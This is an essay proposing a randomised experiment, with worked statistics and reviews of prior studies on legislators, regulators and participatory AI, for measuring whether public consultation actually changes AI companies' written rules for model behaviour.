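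## Designing a test of public input on AI behaviour rules

Because an AI company both runs the consultation and writes the rules, it can pass some of the public's requests to its drafters, hold the others for later, and count how many from each group appear in the new text. The held requests would show how often the drafters make such changes without seeing a request for them. Researchers studying the EPA or ISO usually cannot run this test.

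No AI company appears to have run such a test. The design below is inferred from the strengths and weaknesses of earlier studies.

### Existing guidance and practice

The OECD's *Evaluation Guidelines for Representative Deliberative Processes* cover citizens' assemblies and similar events, in which a broadly representative group studies a question and makes recommendations. The OECD wants the body that commissioned the event to accept each recommendation or publicly justify refusing it, and to publish regular progress reports on those it accepts. Participants should have the final say on the wording of their recommendations, which OpenAI's participants did not have in 2025. The evaluator should have no stake in the event, according to a summary by ASTC, an association of science centres.

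The guidance is less helpful for working out whether the recommendations changed a policy. The OECD suggests interviewing policymakers and comparing policies before and after the event, but acknowledges that attributing a change to the event can be difficult. A company could meet all these criteria by accepting only the recommendations it already planned to carry out. The OECD also called the evaluation of such events an emerging and fragmented practice.

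Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared government consultations on AI in Australia, the United States and Colombia, which drew 510, 326 and 73 comments. They found little sign that officials had used the comments. Colombia's science ministry published its final text six days after comments closed and kept the draft's structure. Aaronson and Moreno looked for public evidence of a response, so they could have missed changes that officials made without explaining them.

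Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 people who build AI systems and interviewed ten of them. Only 4% had involved the general public, although 28% said their system affected the public. Most outside involvement came late, when people tested a prototype. *The Right to AI* (2025), which reviews nine participatory AI projects, links late consultation to a feeling of tokenism. Eight of the ten people Kallina and colleagues interviewed said their employer's commercial interests could conflict with what stakeholders told them, and one described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". The respondents came from the researchers' online networks and a paid survey platform, so they may not be typical of developers at the companies that make the largest models. Still, their answers are a good reason to consult early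 and to let an outsider run the evaluation.

### Publishing a draft that people can contradict

The company would begin by publishing a dated draft that marks which questions are still open. It could also give the outside evaluator a sealed copy of the text it would adopt if nobody commented. Comparing the sealed copy with the published draft would help show whether the company had made the draft deliberately strict so that it could later appear to give way. The sealed copy would be an imperfect counterfactual, because staff may change their minds during the consultation for reasons unrelated to the comments.

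Participants need to read the draft itself so that they can point out gaps the drafters can check, as well as state preferences. Suppose the draft tells the model to recommend a doctor whenever a user mentions a symptom. People who rank sample answers, as OpenAI's participants did, can show that they find this annoying. A nurse who reads the rule might notice that it does not cover users who have already seen a doctor. Participants in *AI-Voyager* (2026), a study in which people used an AI system to explore laws on AI, found places where the text was not specific enough.

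Each participant would then approve a short final version of the request in a standard format, because people who write more may otherwise have more influence. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,947 discussions in which AI agents represented invented people and decided how to split an AI safety budget between four priorities. The instructions that each person gave their agent were varied at random. Agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences as numbers.

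Anthis and colleagues measured influence by comparing the budget a person wanted with the one the group adopted:

similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences between the two budgets

If someone wants to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group settles on 25/25/25/25, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80. The formula measures only preference attainment, but the random instructions make the result causal. An AI model wrote the final budgets, and human drafters might respond differently.

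### Recording decisions and checking the new text

The company would keep a log with the date of each request, who read it, the decision, the reason and any passage that changed. Recording who read it would help distinguish requests the company rejected after reading from those it never opened, which are different problems. Decision-makers often ignore what the public tells them. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 American legislators to look at data on their constituents' opinions. Only 11% did so in the first of two experiments and 2.3% in the second, and those who looked were no better at judging what their constituents thought.

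Two outside coders would then compare the old and new texts and judge whether the company had granted each request fully, partly or not at all. They would not see the log or know which requests the drafters had received, because a coder who expects to find a match is more likely to see one. The coders should compare single instructions, as Fan and Yao did with obligations, since a company may reorganise its whole document between versions. Software could suggest which passages to compare, but people would have to check its work because it has often mistaken substantive changes for editorial ones.

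The company would also show participants the old and new passages and ask whether the change is what they meant. If the nurse asked for fewer referrals to a doctor and the company added "use good judgement", a coder might count that as a partial success even if the nurse saw no success at all. Some people will say yes out of politeness. Asking the same question of people whose requests the drafters had not seen would show how common that is.

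Finally, the company would test its models. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, treats the good test results of Anthropic's public-constitution model as a sign that AI training could become more democratic. But good scores on general tests do not show that a model does what the public asked for. The nurse's request needs its own test questions, which the evaluator should write before the drafters decide anything.

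Companies change many things between releases, so the evaluator could compare the change in behaviour on adopted requests with the change on rejected ones. If the new model refers fewer people to doctors but also moves just as far towards the rejected requests, the new sentence probably caused little of the drop in referrals.

### Holding back a random half of the requests

These steps would give a clear record of what people asked for and what happened next, but would not show what the company would have done without the requests. To find that out, the evaluator would randomly split the finished requests in half, send one half to the drafters and hold back the other until the next revision.

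Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, used a similar method to test whether Wikipedia affects scientific writing. They had experts write new articles on scientific topics, then published a random half and held back the rest. Words from the published articles later appeared more often in journal papers than words from the unpublished ones. Thompson and Hanley point out that the held-back articles had to be written because the comparison depended on their wording. Likewise, participants need to write the held requests before the new rules come out, because the rules would otherwise influence what they write.

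Here is an invented example with 100 requests in each half.

| | Sent to the drafters | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 100 |
| Granted in the new text | 18 | 8 |
| Adoption rate | 18% | 8% |

A company that published only the first column could say that it had adopted 18% of the public's requests. The second column suggests that it would have made about eight of those 18 changes anyway, so the requests caused about ten. Because the test estimates an average effect, it cannot show which ten, or whether the nurse changed the rule.

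The margin of error on a difference between two rates is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two adoption rates and n is the number of requests in each half. If p₁ is 18%, p₂ is 8% and n is 100, the margin is about 9 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 19 points. The result would be statistically significant, but the consultation could have made almost no difference or a large one.

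The company might also have been lucky to detect anything. If the true difference is 10 points, a test with 100 requests in each half has only about a 57% chance of finding a significant one. The usual target is 80%, which requires:

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

This comes to about 174 requests in each half, or 348 in total. A company that can recruit 1,000 participants could collect that many, as long as the participants make enough distinct requests.

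The evaluator can check whether adoption rises when the drafters receive the held requests in the next round. If it stays at 8%, either the first result was partly due to chance or the drafters have become less responsive.

### Experiments on legislators and regulators

Researchers have already run randomised tests of whether officials respond to outsiders. The tests described here concern votes, public support for bills and enforcement, not the drafting of technical rules. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals and sent a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. They were much more likely than the other legislators to vote in line with local opinion.

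In four other experiments, reported in *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023), three lobbyists gave information about bills to randomly chosen state legislators. This did not make the legislators more likely to support the bills publicly. In one of the experiments, a legislative staffer also gave other legislators the same information about veterans' bills. The staffer's briefings raised the share of bills that legislators co-sponsored to 27%, from 16% in the control group.

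The staffer's effect shrank from about 10 points to 4 when the researchers adjusted for chance differences between the bills in each group. A company could reduce such differences by sorting requests by topic and importance, then randomising within each category. The experiment also suggests that who delivers a request may affect the outcome, so the same person should deliver them all.

In the largest of these experiments, described in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) had volunteers complain about factories in China that broke pollution limits. Public complaints on social media cut later violations by more than 60% compared with a control group. Private complaints with nearly the same wording cut them by about 25%. Regulators already had the emissions data, so they learned from the complaints only that people were unhappy. When the researchers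 added ten likes and ten shares to a post, regulators became 40% more likely to reply.

If the same is true of AI companies, a test that keeps requests private until the new text comes out will find a smaller effect than a public campaign would have. Publishing the requests at the start would avoid this, but drafters could then see the half that the test withholds from them. Keeping the requests private is the better way to test whether arguments persuade drafters, and the company can publish them all afterwards.

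### What could distort the result

The drafters may hear about held requests elsewhere. If they read the same idea in a newspaper that would have printed it without the consultation, the comparison is still correct. If a participant posts a held request online or a colleague mentions it at lunch, the consultation has influenced both halves and the test will underestimate its effect. Suppose the drafters learn of 30% of the held requests in this way and treat them like the requests they were given. Adoption in the held half rises from 8% to 11%, the gap shrinks to 7 points, and the company needs about 390 requests in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

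Leaks are hard to measure afterwards. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, re-examined the New Mexico experiment for signs that legislators had shared the survey results, and first estimated that the total effect was twice as large as the original study reported. In 2016 he corrected a coding error and concluded there was not enough evidence of sharing. Buntaine and colleagues planned for leaks by targeting 95% of factories in some cities and 70% in others, to see whether untargeted factories behaved differently where complaints were more common. A company could likewise send the drafters most of the requests about some chapters and few about others. But a behaviour document has far fewer chapters than China has cities, so this would detect only large leaks.

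Overlapping requests cause a different error. If 20 people ask for the nurse's change and the evaluator randomises their requests separately, about ten will reach the drafters and the other ten will succeed or fail with them, which shrinks the measured gap between the two groups. Conflicting requests exaggerate the gap, because granting the one the drafters received means rejecting the other. The evaluator should therefore group all the requests about one issue and randomise the groups. Grouping reduces the amount of evidence. If the 200 requests are really 50 demands, each made by four people, the confidence interval in the example widens to about −8 to 28 points.

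Minor requests can also hide what happened to important ones. The totals below are the same as before.

| | Sent to the drafters | Held back | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor requests | 18 of 80 | 6 of 80 | 15 points |
| Major requests | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 | −10 points |
| All requests | 18 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 10 points |

The major requests are too few to show that asking made things worse, but nothing here suggests the public changed anything important. This pattern is realistic, since agencies in Shapiro's study granted clarifications more readily than substantive changes. A company that knows outsiders are watching its adoption rate also has a reason to accept easy requests. Participants and an independent panel should rate the importance of each request before the draw, and the company should report results separately for major and minor requests. It may need to leave out many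 minor requests to have enough major ones.

### Objections

The test measures whether public requests had an effect on the rules, and the company remains free to reject them. That freedom matters for safety rules because most people have no way of knowing which details would help someone build a weapon, and a popular request can be dangerous. The company could rightly reject every request on a topic, in which case both halves would show 0%. It could also close some topics at the start and leave them out of the test. The main risk is that managers will treat a high adoption rate as a target, so the company should publish the rate without promising to raise it.

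Companies also cannot publish every reason. Explaining why a model refuses certain chemistry questions might help people get around the refusal. The public log could give a general category, such as "security", while the outside evaluator reads the full reason and reports how often the company used that category. The random comparison does not depend on the reasons, so it would work even if the company kept all of them secret.

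Anthis and colleagues suggest that AI agents could represent people in discussions that involve information a company cannot share. In their experiment with 746 people, participants rated this as fairer than giving their views to a single AI system, though most preferred to take part themselves. These results show how people feel about the process. People would still have to trust that the agent had argued their case properly, since they could not read the discussion.

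Holding back input may seem unfair to the people who gave it. The company should tell them about the draw before they sign up and guarantee that the drafters will consider every held request in the next round. If staff cannot read everything at once, some requests will have to wait anyway, and a random draw is fairer than letting staff choose. Reports that a rule is causing serious harm should go straight to the drafters and stay out of the experiment, but the test would then not measure the effect of urgent reports, which may be the input that companies take most seriously.

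The last objection is that input can be valuable even if it changes nothing. *Do Open Comment Processes Increase Regulatory Compliance?* (Morgan, Mason and Shupp, 2016) reports a laboratory game in which people were less likely to break a rule if they had been able to comment on it, although they had no vote. This benefit may not carry over to AI behaviour rules, because the model has to follow them, not the people who comment. Input can also be valuable because it keeps a good rule in place, and the test can detect this if participants may ask the company to keep a passage and the evaluator randomises those requests too. If a company values consultation mainly for building trust, it can measure trust with a survey, but it should not tell participants that they are helping to write the rules.
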